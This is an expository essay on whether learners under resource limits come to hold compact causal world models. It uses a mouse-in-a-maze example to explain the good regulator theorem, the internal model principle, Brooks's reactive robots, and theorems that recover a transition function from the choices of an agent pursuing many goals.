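# Do resource-limited learners converge on compact causal models of the world, built from concepts?

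## The claim, its parts and the vocabulary it needs

A world model is information inside a system, such as an animal's brain or an artificial neural network, from which one could predict how the system's surroundings will behave. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Learners have to predict and control their environments with limited memory, computation and data. A later, stronger claim is that this pushes them towards a compact, causal model made of reusable concepts, with quick heuristics working on top.

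Here, a learner is any system that changes in response to feedback from its environment, such as a neural network in training or a lineage under natural selection. Selection pressure is feedback that keeps or strengthens what does well and removes or weakens what does badly. A concept, such as "door", is a part of a model that summarises many details and is used in many predictions. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and leads directly from a recognised condition to an action. If the claim is true, someone who knows only the conditions that shaped a learner can infer a good deal about what is inside it.

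### A mouse in a changing maze

Suppose a mouse leaves its nest every evening to look for food in a maze. The experimenter occasionally moves some of the walls. Whenever a timer goes off, it releases food into a dish at the far end and switches on a lamp above the dish.

The mouse might store only a table of reactions, such as turning left at one junction and going straight on at another. Such a table can be large. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* compared real mice with a simulated learner whose table had 944 entries, one for each combination of a place in the arena and a direction of travel. A table works well while the maze stays the same. If a wall blocks the usual route, a mouse following the old entry still runs into the wall, and the table has no information about which other routes are open. The mouse can update the table only through new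 successes and failures.

With a predictive model, the mouse would store which place it reaches when it moves from another. When it met the new wall, it could remove the blocked link, compare the remaining routes and take the shortest, even if it had never found food that way before. It would also have learned to expect food when the lamp lights.

That last expectation is wrong if a cleaner switches on the lamp by hand. Light and food have always come together, so a model of which events occur together gives the mouse no reason to doubt that they will again. A causal model would include the timer as the cause of both. A mouse with this model would ignore the lamp if it saw someone switch it on, keep visiting the dish after the bulb had burnt out, and not bother pressing a pedal that worked only the lamp.

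Real mammals do not fit neatly into any of these types. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared nine rats, 18 people (in virtual reality) and several kinds of simulated learner in a maze made from a ten-by-ten grid of removable squares. All of them went through the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. Simulated learners that used only stored action values, which researchers call model-free, tended to linger behind a new barrier and often failed when the way round it led away from the goal. Those that searched a model did best, though they had to explore after each change to update the model. The rats and the people both behaved most like a learner with a "successor representation", a stored prediction of which places tend to follow from each place. Such a learner combines this prediction with a record of where the rewards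 are, and does not search. This kind of learner was the best fit on 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's.

The most famous evidence that rats have mental maps is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1946 Edward Tolman and colleagues blocked a familiar path and found that many rats chose a new one that pointed straight at the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this design and found shortcutting above chance in 17% of them. Experiments with other designs have supported the idea better. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, modelled how mice learned a reconfigurable labyrinth and concluded that much of the learning happens before the animal meets its first reward, when a table filled in only by rewards would still be blank.

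### States, policies, probabilities and causes

The state of an environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. Here, that means where the mouse is, where the walls are, and whether the timer is about to go off. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent's senses. An action is what the agent does. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, written P(s′ | s, a). A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, given its goal and what it has observed so far.

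Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. Suppose an ideal policy would bring the mouse to the food on 90 evenings out of 100, and the mouse manages 72. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) expresses the shortfall as a failure rate δ, where the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Since 72 is 0.8 × 90, the mouse has δ = 0.2. The ten evenings on which no policy could have succeeded do not add to its regret.

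The upright bar in P(s′ | s, a) marks a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Picture a simpler maze with two arms and food in the left or the right arm equally often. On 80% of the evenings when the food is on the left, the mouse catches a smell at the left entrance; on evenings when the food is on the right it does so only 20% of the time. Bayes' rule turns these figures round to give the probability that the food is on the left, given the smell:

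P(left | smell) = P(smell | left) × P(left) / P(smell) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The resulting probabilities of the possible states of the world, given the evidence, are called the posterior. The posterior also depends on what the mouse had reason to believe beforehand. If the food were on the left only one evening in five, the same smell would raise the probability that it is there tonight to only one half.

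Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, which is one bit for two equally likely arms. Ten left-or-right choices in a row give 1,024 possible routes, and if all are equally likely, the entropy is ten bits. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* uses roughly this measure when it reports that mice made correct "10-bit choices" after only ten rewards. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-armed maze, the mouse starts with one bit of uncertainty about where the food is. Whether the smell is present or absent, the odds become 80 to 20 in favor of one arm or the other, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The smell therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the food.

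None of these quantities distinguishes the timer from the lamp. That requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Here one arrow runs from timer to lamp and another from timer to food. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. On the graph, this deletes the arrows that lead into that variable. Suppose the timer goes off in one minute out of ten. Then P(food | lamp on) is 1, because the lamp normally lights only when food drops. But P(food | do(lamp = on)), the probability of food after somebody has forced the lamp on, is still 0.1. A transition function already covers one kind of intervention, the agent's own actions, and a causal model also covers interventions on variables the agent may never have touched.

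### The argument from selection

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the theory of agents, gave a general argument for the claim in 2022. It can be summarized in five premises.

1. Feedback depends on regularities that link the learner's actions to its environment. The mouse eats when its turns fit the layout of the maze, so a rule that survives many evenings of eating or going hungry carries information about that layout. This holds even for a learner that guesses blindly and keeps whatever worked.

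2. The learner does not know in advance which regularities matter. It therefore pays to pick up a great many of them and look among them for the ones on which feedback turns. The premise needs a varied life behind it. A mouse that had to know only one thing every evening, left or right, could safely ignore everything else about the maze.

3. Distant effects depend on many intermediate variables. Ruthenis pictures the environment as a causal graph in which every variable takes its next value from those with arrows into it. If the learner can set the rewarded variable directly, it needs to know nothing more. If several links lie in between, the effect arrives several steps later, and at each link other influences mix in. The best action then depends on a widening cone of variables, most of them out of sight.

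4. Storage and computation cost something. Otherwise the learner could hold the right reaction to every situation in one enormous table. In *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* (2022), Ruthenis imagines a memory that holds a fixed number of ready-made responses, spread as widely as possible over the situations that could arise. Faced with something new, the learner borrows from the nearest stored case. Borrowing fails once the environment is so varied that a typical situation has no stored case near enough, and the learner then has to work out what state the world is in and compute a response to it.

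5. The world has structure that a learner can reuse. Often the influences along a causal chain cancel out or move together, so that a short summary can replace a long list of details. If they never did, a learner short of memory would simply do badly.

The conclusion is that selection favours a compact causal model, with heuristics that respond to features of the model ("if the gate is shut, go round by the north corridor") as well as to raw sensation.

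The argument relies heavily on its premise about storage, which is easy to overrate because what matters is the variety a learner actually meets. *Mice in the Manhattan Maze*, by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, describes a maze with 2¹²¹ possible layouts, about 2.7 × 10³⁶, and no brain could store a separate entry for each. But the mice learned only three layouts of nine turns each, which would fit in a tiny table. Ruthenis also assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, but admits to not knowing which measure of similarity would make this true.

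The argument also does not show that the learner's model will be causal. Ruthenis describes a world model as a set of statistical correlations, and the premises support nothing stronger for a learner that only watches. The mouse that trusts the lamp, for example, has found a real correlation. Causal knowledge must come from elsewhere, presumably from acting and seeing what follows. The argument identifies a pressure toward the model that would serve a learner best, but does not prove that any given learning process will arrive at it. Ruthenis thinks the reasoning strongly supports the need for a world model, at least in sufficiently varied environments, but does not think it supports goal-directed search over the model as strongly.

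### Six claims that need separating

"Learners converge on compact causal models built from concepts" contains at least six claims. Five of them presuppose or assert a model of some kind, since a model has to exist before it can be causal or compact. Apart from this shared dependence on a model, any of the claims could be true while others are false, as the mouse example can illustrate.

| Claim | A case in which it holds and another fails |
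|---|---|
| A model exists | The mouse predicts food from the lamp but has no inkling of the timer, so its model is not causal. |
| It is causal | The mouse knows what would follow from moving any wall or switch, but stores every case separately, so its model is not compact. |
| It is compact | A short formula gives the length of every route, and no part of the formula corresponds to a door or a corridor. |
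| It has concepts as parts | Doors and corridors are separate parts of the map, but every door is simply open or shut, with no degrees of belief. |
| It is probabilistic | The mouse keeps a tally at each junction of how often food lay each way. Its odds are accurate, and it knows nothing about causes. |
| It is the same across learners | Two littermates with the same training end up with identical tables of reactions and no further model. |

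People conflate the six partly because the central term, "world model", is loose. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. The label covers both systems that predict the results of actions and video generators that do not represent actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term broadly as any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions.

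Authors differ even on what it means to say that a model exists. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask whether a simple function, such as a linear one, could turn a network's internal activity into a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. Their criterion does not consider the effects of actions, and perfect performance is not enough to meet it. A program that looked up the next board in noughts and crosses from a list of move sequences would never make a mistake, but they still find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They regard a probabilistic causal model as a very strong sense of the term.

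Richens and colleagues instead define a world model as an approximation to the transition function with limited error, and they ask whether one could recover it from the agent's policy, however that policy is produced. By this definition a table of reactions could qualify, provided it served enough different goals. A proof that such a model exists therefore does not establish whether the agent has the kind of internal state that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have in mind. Causal models need a separate theorem with its own conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) derives an approximate causal model from low regret across a large set of changes to the environment, which requires more than competence in one unchanging environment.

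### Brooks: the world as its own model

The main opposing view predates Ruthenis's argument by three decades. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model." He was criticizing an earlier generation of mobile robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart at Stanford, which sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model and planned a path inside it. They were very slow, even in specially prepared rooms, and spent much of their computing time on perception and model-building. Like Ruthenis, Brooks started from limited resources, but he drew the opposite conclusion, because building a model uses up those resources and a robot with working sensors can just look again.

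Brooks's best example was Herbert, a robot that his student Jonathan Connell built to collect drink cans from offices. Herbert kept no internal record for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour-producing modules did not communicate with one another. One module drove the robot until a can lay in front of its arm. The arm started to move when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. The distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied, so the can in its hand did the job of a memory. Herbert did not plan paths or build maps, though observers thought it did. It picked up cans more than a hundred times, but Brooks reports only one complete errand, in a final demonstration.

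*Mice in a labyrinth* gives Brooks some support. Local turning rules largely explain how live mice searched the maze, and their search pattern requires no global memory of places visited.

Brooks, however, rejected only a complete, central, symbolic model that a separate planner consults. He complained that critics had misread him as denying that a competent machine may contain any model. Another robot from his laboratory, Maja Mataric's Toto, wandered through offices and built a map of landmarks out of small linked processing units. When Toto had to reach a landmark, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's unit to the unit for the robot's current position, where it provided a direction to travel. Brooks credited such systems with predictions, plans and goals. By the definition at the head of this section, Toto has a world model, and its map is fairly compact.

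So the disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. It concerns how often a learner needs information that its senses are not currently supplying. Herbert's task required little such information, since the can was either in view or in the hand. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals fall due at its next step, even a perfect policy need not reveal anything definite about the transition function, which fits Brooks's view. A mouse at a junction is in a different position if its best turn depends on a wall three corridors away, because it cannot see that wall from the junction.

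## What it takes to have a model: from thermostats to stored beliefs

Whether a robot like Herbert has a model depends on how strictly we define "model". Most of the theorems that appear to prove that any successful agent must have a model use the word in a weak sense, so their conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

A system can have a model in three senses. In the weakest, it has a *dependent output*, meaning that what it does depends on the state of its surroundings, as a heater's setting may depend on the weather. A system has *interpretable beliefs* if an observer can match each of its inner states with a belief about the surroundings, and the matched beliefs change as they should when evidence arrives. It has a *stored posterior* if its inner state determines how probable each state of the world is, given everything the system has observed.

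### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" by proving that a brain has to model its environment to regulate it well. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* documents that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since cited the result as proof that good agents need internal models.

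The set-up has three variables: the state of the system S, the regulator's action R, and the outcome Z, which S and R together determine. For example, S might be the weather, R the setting of a heater and Z the temperature of a room. The regulator's policy, P(R | S), gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as it can be. This measure doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a heater that kept the room at 60 degrees in all weathers would count as a perfect regulator.

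Suppose that half of all days are mild and half are cold. On mild days the heater stays off and the room is at 20 degrees. On cold days the heater comes on nine times out of ten and brings the room to 20 degrees, but otherwise it stays off and the room is at 12. The room is at 20 degrees on 95% of days and at 12 on 5%, so the entropy of the room's temperature is about 0.29 bits. If the heater comes on more reliably in the cold, the room is at 20 degrees more often and the entropy falls, reaching zero when the heater comes on every cold day.

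The same step works in general. If a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes with an action that leads to another, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. It may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by picking one of the actions, which leaves a rule that assigns a single action to each state.

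The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. It does not cover "every good regulator", because, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge, others may do equally well. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise is not necessarily simpler to build. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem has much bearing on neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

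The larger problem is that the test is too easy to pass. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball drops in whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function, so by this definition the putter is a model of where the hole is, even though its angle does not depend on the hole. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the opposite case, a regulator that copies the system's state straight to its output. The output depends on the state, but the regulator has not computed anything. The proof also assumes that the regulator has access to the true state of the system, whereas a mouse in a maze must estimate where the food is from smell alone.

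A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 handles the case of a constant response by measuring how much a policy's actions depend on the initial state. A 2025 guide to the theorem, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs reduce noise without responding to it, which the guide calls a blind policy. The headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave, so their state carries information about the sound. Touchette and Lloyd proved that if a policy removes more bits of entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must share at least as many bits of mutual information with the initial state as the extra bits removed. The converse does not hold. Someone who can see a five-digit binary string and has to match it may enter the opposite of every digit, so that the entry carries all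 five bits of information about the string but never matches it.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that could produce the record of outcomes. If switching the regulator on shortens this program by Δ bits, then any particular explanation of the record in which the world and regulator share M bits of structure has a probability of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), under a prior that favours short programs. This makes unrelated pairs poor explanations of strong regulation but does not exclude them. For example, a regulator that only presses an off switch can shut down a very complicated world with which it shares almost no structure.

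### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a stricter result. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves that under certain conditions a controller that is on target must contain a faithful copy of the dynamics of the outside process it is tracking.

The simplest case is a constant disturbance, such as a steady draught in a heated room. A heater that responds only to the current error leaves the room slightly cold, because with no error it would give no heat. Adding an integrator, which sums past errors, solves the problem. The sum grows until the heat matches the loss, and then stays constant. This constant sum inside the controller now corresponds to the constant draught outside it. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out an integrator of this kind in a published model of how the bacterium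 *E. coli* adapts to a steady concentration of a chemical.

The internal model principle assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect, that the outside process determines the pattern into which the whole system settles, and that the controller's states reveal the state of that process. It also assumes that the controller takes no input from outside while it is on target. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, object that many control strategies violate this last assumption. A controller that must stay within some margin of its target despite noise has to keep reacting to the noise.

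Even a system that meets all the conditions may not have a genuine model. Thobani shows that the spring in a bicycle's suspension can satisfy them, because its length mirrors the height of the ground under the wheel. But the spring has this information only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, and nobody could run it forward to predict the ground ahead. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to supply predictions that the agent can use.

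### Why a small memory stores the posterior

Wentworth begins his repair by dropping the assumption that the regulator has perfect information. The regulator receives evidence about the system and picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior probabilities for the system's state, the same action is best after both. The regulator therefore behaves as if it computed the posterior and acted on that alone.

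This is still a result about behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 post that proves a similar result for regulators that minimize entropy, stresses that neither version shows how a regulator works inside. A mouse with only the reflex "smell on the left, turn left" could behave in exactly this way.

To draw a conclusion about what is inside the learner, Wentworth splits the evidence into two rounds. In the first, the learner observes something about the world, stores a memory of it, and loses access to the original evidence. In the second, it receives a message that determines which decision it faces, and it has to act using only the memory and the message. Storing information takes resources, so the memory should hold as little as possible without making any decision worse.

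Suppose two bodies of evidence lead to the same posterior. Whatever message comes later, each possible result of an action has the same probability in both cases, so the same action is best. Information about which of the two was received could never improve a decision, so the smallest memory leaves it out.

Now suppose that the two posteriors differ. Wentworth requires the later decisions to be varied enough that at least one of them has a different best action under each posterior. If the learner had stored the same memory in both cases, it would respond to that decision in the same way both times, and once it would be wrong. Its memories must therefore differ. The smallest sufficient memory separates two bodies of evidence exactly when their posteriors differ, so it stores the posterior, in some code or other. (This version of the proof assumes that there is only one best strategy. Wentworth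 sketches how to extend it to ties.)

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The learner makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the learner has to keep some of it until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, and the learner keeps the minimum that optimal decisions allow.
4. For any two different posteriors, some later message poses a decision on which they call for different actions.

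The theorem requires perfect decisions and a minimal memory. Training guarantees neither, and the proof does not cover learners that only come close. The theorem therefore does not show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, as an enthusiastic comment under Wentworth's post took it to imply. A stored posterior also does not have to be causal.

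### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose a learner watches ten flips of a coin. It does not know the coin's bias, and beforehand every bias is equally likely. Like ten left-or-right turns in a maze, the flips have 1,024 possible sequences, so a full record takes ten bits. If the coin lands heads with probability q, any particular sequence with h heads has probability

q^h × (1 − q)^(10 − h).

The formula does not depend on the order of the flips, so all sequences with seven heads lead to the same posterior over q. The learner can forget which flips came up heads and store only the number of heads, which has eleven possible values, from 0 to 10, and takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

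Whether the learner needs all of those 3.5 bits depends on what it will have to decide. Suppose somebody will later offer it a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads, at a price not yet known. After h heads in ten flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/12, which is about 58% after six heads and 67% after seven. A ticket at 60 cents is therefore worth buying after seven heads but not after six. For any two counts, some price makes the ticket worth buying after the higher count but not after the lower one, so a learner that has to do as well as possible at every price must store the exact count. The count is also enough for every other bet on the coin's future flips, because it determines the posterior.

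With fewer possible bets, the learner can manage with less. If the price will be either 35 or 65 cents, it needs to remember only whether there were 0 to 3 heads, 4 to 6, or 7 to 10, which takes about 1.6 bits. If it knows in advance that it will face a single bet at even odds, one bit is enough: back heads or back tails. (After exactly five heads, either will do.)

The learner with one bit of memory bets as well as any learner could, without storing a posterior. You couldn't tell from its memory whether the coin had landed heads six times or ten. A learner has to keep the fuller record when it doesn't know which of several decisions it will face, and theorems about agents with many goals rely on the same kind of variety.

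### Beliefs that an observer supplies

The learner can carry out Bayes' rule by adding one to a tally of heads or a tally of tails after each flip, without storing the whole sequence. A pair of mechanical counters at the gates of a football ground performs the same additions. Their readings can be treated as beliefs about a coin only if somebody supplies a map from readings to posteriors.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) builds its theorem on maps of this kind. In its setup, an agent and its environment change together in discrete steps, without randomness. An observer labels some of their joint states as good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include a safe region, a set of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

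Virgo and colleagues derive the agent's beliefs from the safe region. For each inner state of the agent, they list the environment states that occur with it in the region, and they attribute to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of those states. The beliefs assign no probabilities to the listed states. They update correctly because the agent and environment stay within the region, so the environment's next state is always on the list for the agent's next inner state. Every state in the region is good, so the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

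The result follows almost directly from these definitions, so it applies to every good regulator in this setting, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one inner state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the world is in some state where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose inner state changes with every clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that an engineer should begin by building a model.

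In their account, the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which safe region to use. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but they usually allow more than one interpretation.

### A thermostat and a cart that follows light

Take a thermostat that switches a heater on when its sensor reads 20 degrees or less and off when it reads 24 or more. Between those readings, it leaves the heater as it was. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off.

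The thermostat has a dependent output, since the heater is always on at 20 degrees and always off at 24. However, it does not meet the strict test of the 1970 theorem, because at 22 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that wait for an error before they act. They preferred the example of a cow in an icy wind, whose skin senses the cold and triggers extra heat before the blood has cooled. They still held that their theorem covered both kinds of regulator, but a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argued that it does not cover a room thermostat.

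An observer can also attribute beliefs to the thermostat. Left alone, the room cycles between 20 and 24 degrees. If the observer takes this range as the safe region, "heater on" stands for the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "heater off" for the belief that it is between 21 and 24. A second observer might instead choose the largest region from which the room never leaves the range of 19 to 25 degrees. "Heater on" then stands for 19 to 24, and "heater off" for 20 to 25. The beliefs attributed to the same thermostat therefore depend on the region the observer chooses, but in both cases the two beliefs are nearly identical.

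The thermostat has no stored posterior. A reading of 22 leaves no uncertainty about the temperature, but afterwards the thermostat retains only whether the heater is on. It doesn't need to store the temperature, because it takes a new reading at every step and always faces the same decision.

Researchers in artificial life build simple lifelike agents in simulation or hardware, and many of these agents succeed with no evident model. Virgo and colleagues mention Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles and Randall Beer's simulated agents. One of Braitenberg's simplest designs is a cart with two light sensors, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel speed up, so the cart turns towards the lamp.

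The cart's output depends on where the lamp is. If the cart reliably stays near the lamp, an observer can interpret a stronger reading on the left as a belief that the lamp is on the left, though the next reading will completely replace that belief. When the lamp goes out, nothing in the cart indicates where it was. Agents like this are a problem for the 1970 paper's title if it is read as a claim about stored information. They do not contradict Wentworth's theorem, because their task does not meet its conditions.

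Suppose instead that the lamp flashes once and goes out, and a later signal determines whether the cart must drive to the spot, keep away from it or stop halfway. Direct wiring from sensors to wheels cannot handle this task, because the cart has to store the lamp's location until the signal comes.

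## Why success at many goals requires a model of the environment

The cart has to remember where the lamp flashed because it does not know in advance which of three errands the signal will set. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that might be given almost any goal its environment allows. They prove that if the agent does reasonably well at all of these goals, an outsider can work out how the environment behaves just by seeing which actions the agent picks for each goal. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was trained.

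### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities stay fixed, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent's policy involves no randomness.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals. Each one specifies a state to reach or an action to take now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, "Get to the door eventually, and be on the far side one step later" has two sub-goals. The agent has to meet them in order, and if it misses one set for the next step, it fails the whole goal. The depth of a goal, n, is its number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

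The failure rate δ is again the agent's shortfall relative to the best possible chance of success, but here it is a limit that must hold for every goal up to depth n. This is demanding, because an agent that does well at a thousand goals but always fails at one achievable goal has a failure rate of 1.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the maze contains a swing door that sometimes sticks, and each push gets the mouse through with a fixed probability P. The outsider sets the mouse a goal in which it first turns left or right, then pushes the door ten times, coming back after each push. If the mouse turned left, it meets the goal by getting through at most k times. If it turned right, it must get through more than k times.

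The opening turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the mouse to one of the options. The mouse can always find its way back and has no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on P. The number of successful pushes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten flips of a biased coin.

If P is 0.7, the mouse has a 35% chance of getting through at most six times and a 62% chance of getting through at most seven times. A perfect mouse therefore turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The outsider raises k from 0 to 10, sees the mouse switch from right to left at 7, and estimates P as 7/10. The outsider needs to see only the opening turns, so the mouse does not have to push the door.

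An imperfect mouse can switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With δ = 0.1 it still has to switch at 7, because a wrong turn at 6 or 7 would reduce its best chance of success by more than a tenth. With δ = 0.5 it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. It cannot switch at 5, where turning left would succeed 15% of the time and turning right 85%.

By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, the outsider recovers the whole transition function. The error in each estimate P̂ satisfies

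|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

The formula starts from the binomial standard deviation of the proportion of successes in N attempts, which is √(P(1−P)/N). Dividing by 1 − δ under the root allows for the agent's imperfection. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the opening turn uses one more. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the 2 and the n − 1 in the formula.

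| Probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Attempts N | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 250 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |

In the third row, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but its goals are deep enough that its choices still determine P to within 0.1. For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter limit on the error, which shrinks roughly as 1/n.

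In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen at all. If a door opens on one push in a hundred, a perfect mouse that pushes it 25 times has a 78% chance of never getting through. So the mouse bets on "at most k" for every k, exactly as it would if the door never opened.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. At a depth of 600, the greatest they tried, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most.

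Deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and then hardly changed. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own mistakes about the environment.

These errors are larger than they look. The 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to one, so they average 0.05. If the mean includes impossible transitions, as the paper's description implies, guessing zero every time would give a mean error of 0.05. Only agents trained for about 4,000 steps or more led to a better estimate.

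In the experiment, the method worked for agents that did well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about any of them. This shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. However, all the agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment does not show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

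### Why immediate goals reveal so little

An agent that must reach every goal in a single step needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. Suppose a mouse has to get through one of two doors on its next move. The left door is the better choice whether the left and right doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that even perfect choices do not constrain any transition probability when all the goals are immediate.

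Those choices still carry some information. The mouse's preference for the left door indicates that the left door opens at least as often as the right, but turning "more often" into a number requires a standard to measure against. In the deeper goals, that standard is the count of successes in N attempts.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided that δ is below one half. Without this condition, an agent could choose its first move by coin toss and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing could be inferred from its choices. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, the largest possible error rises from 0.105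 to about 0.19.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written as a list of permitted sequences, the goal "at most 12 successes in 25 pushes" has almost 17 million entries, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. Cifuentes replaces these lists with a choice between two sequences, such as a single success or a run of failures. Suppose a perfect mouse would rather bet on three failures in a row than on a single success, but would rather bet on a single success than on four failures in a row. Then P must be at most (1 − P)³ and at least (1 − P)⁴, which places it between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents without randomness, this method's error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

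The theorem also survives when the agent sees its environment only partly, or not at all. A blind mouse that wandered at random would eventually push the door 25 times, and its chance of success would be the same as a sighted mouse's. The only thing it has to get right is the opening turn, and for that its policy must reflect P. (Such a mouse would have to get this knowledge from feedback on earlier successes, or inherit it.)

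Cifuentes finds this result counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. Success depends on the true state of the world, so the mouse can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the mouse observes, a blind mouse would not need to know anything about the door. The result might also fail if the mouse were penalized for taking too long, since it relies on random wandering being as good as any other way back.

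*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles partial observation by making every goal a bet on future observations, in which the agent must predict whether some event will occur if it carries out a given series of actions. The paper also replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret, so a few complete failures no longer make the theorem vacuous.

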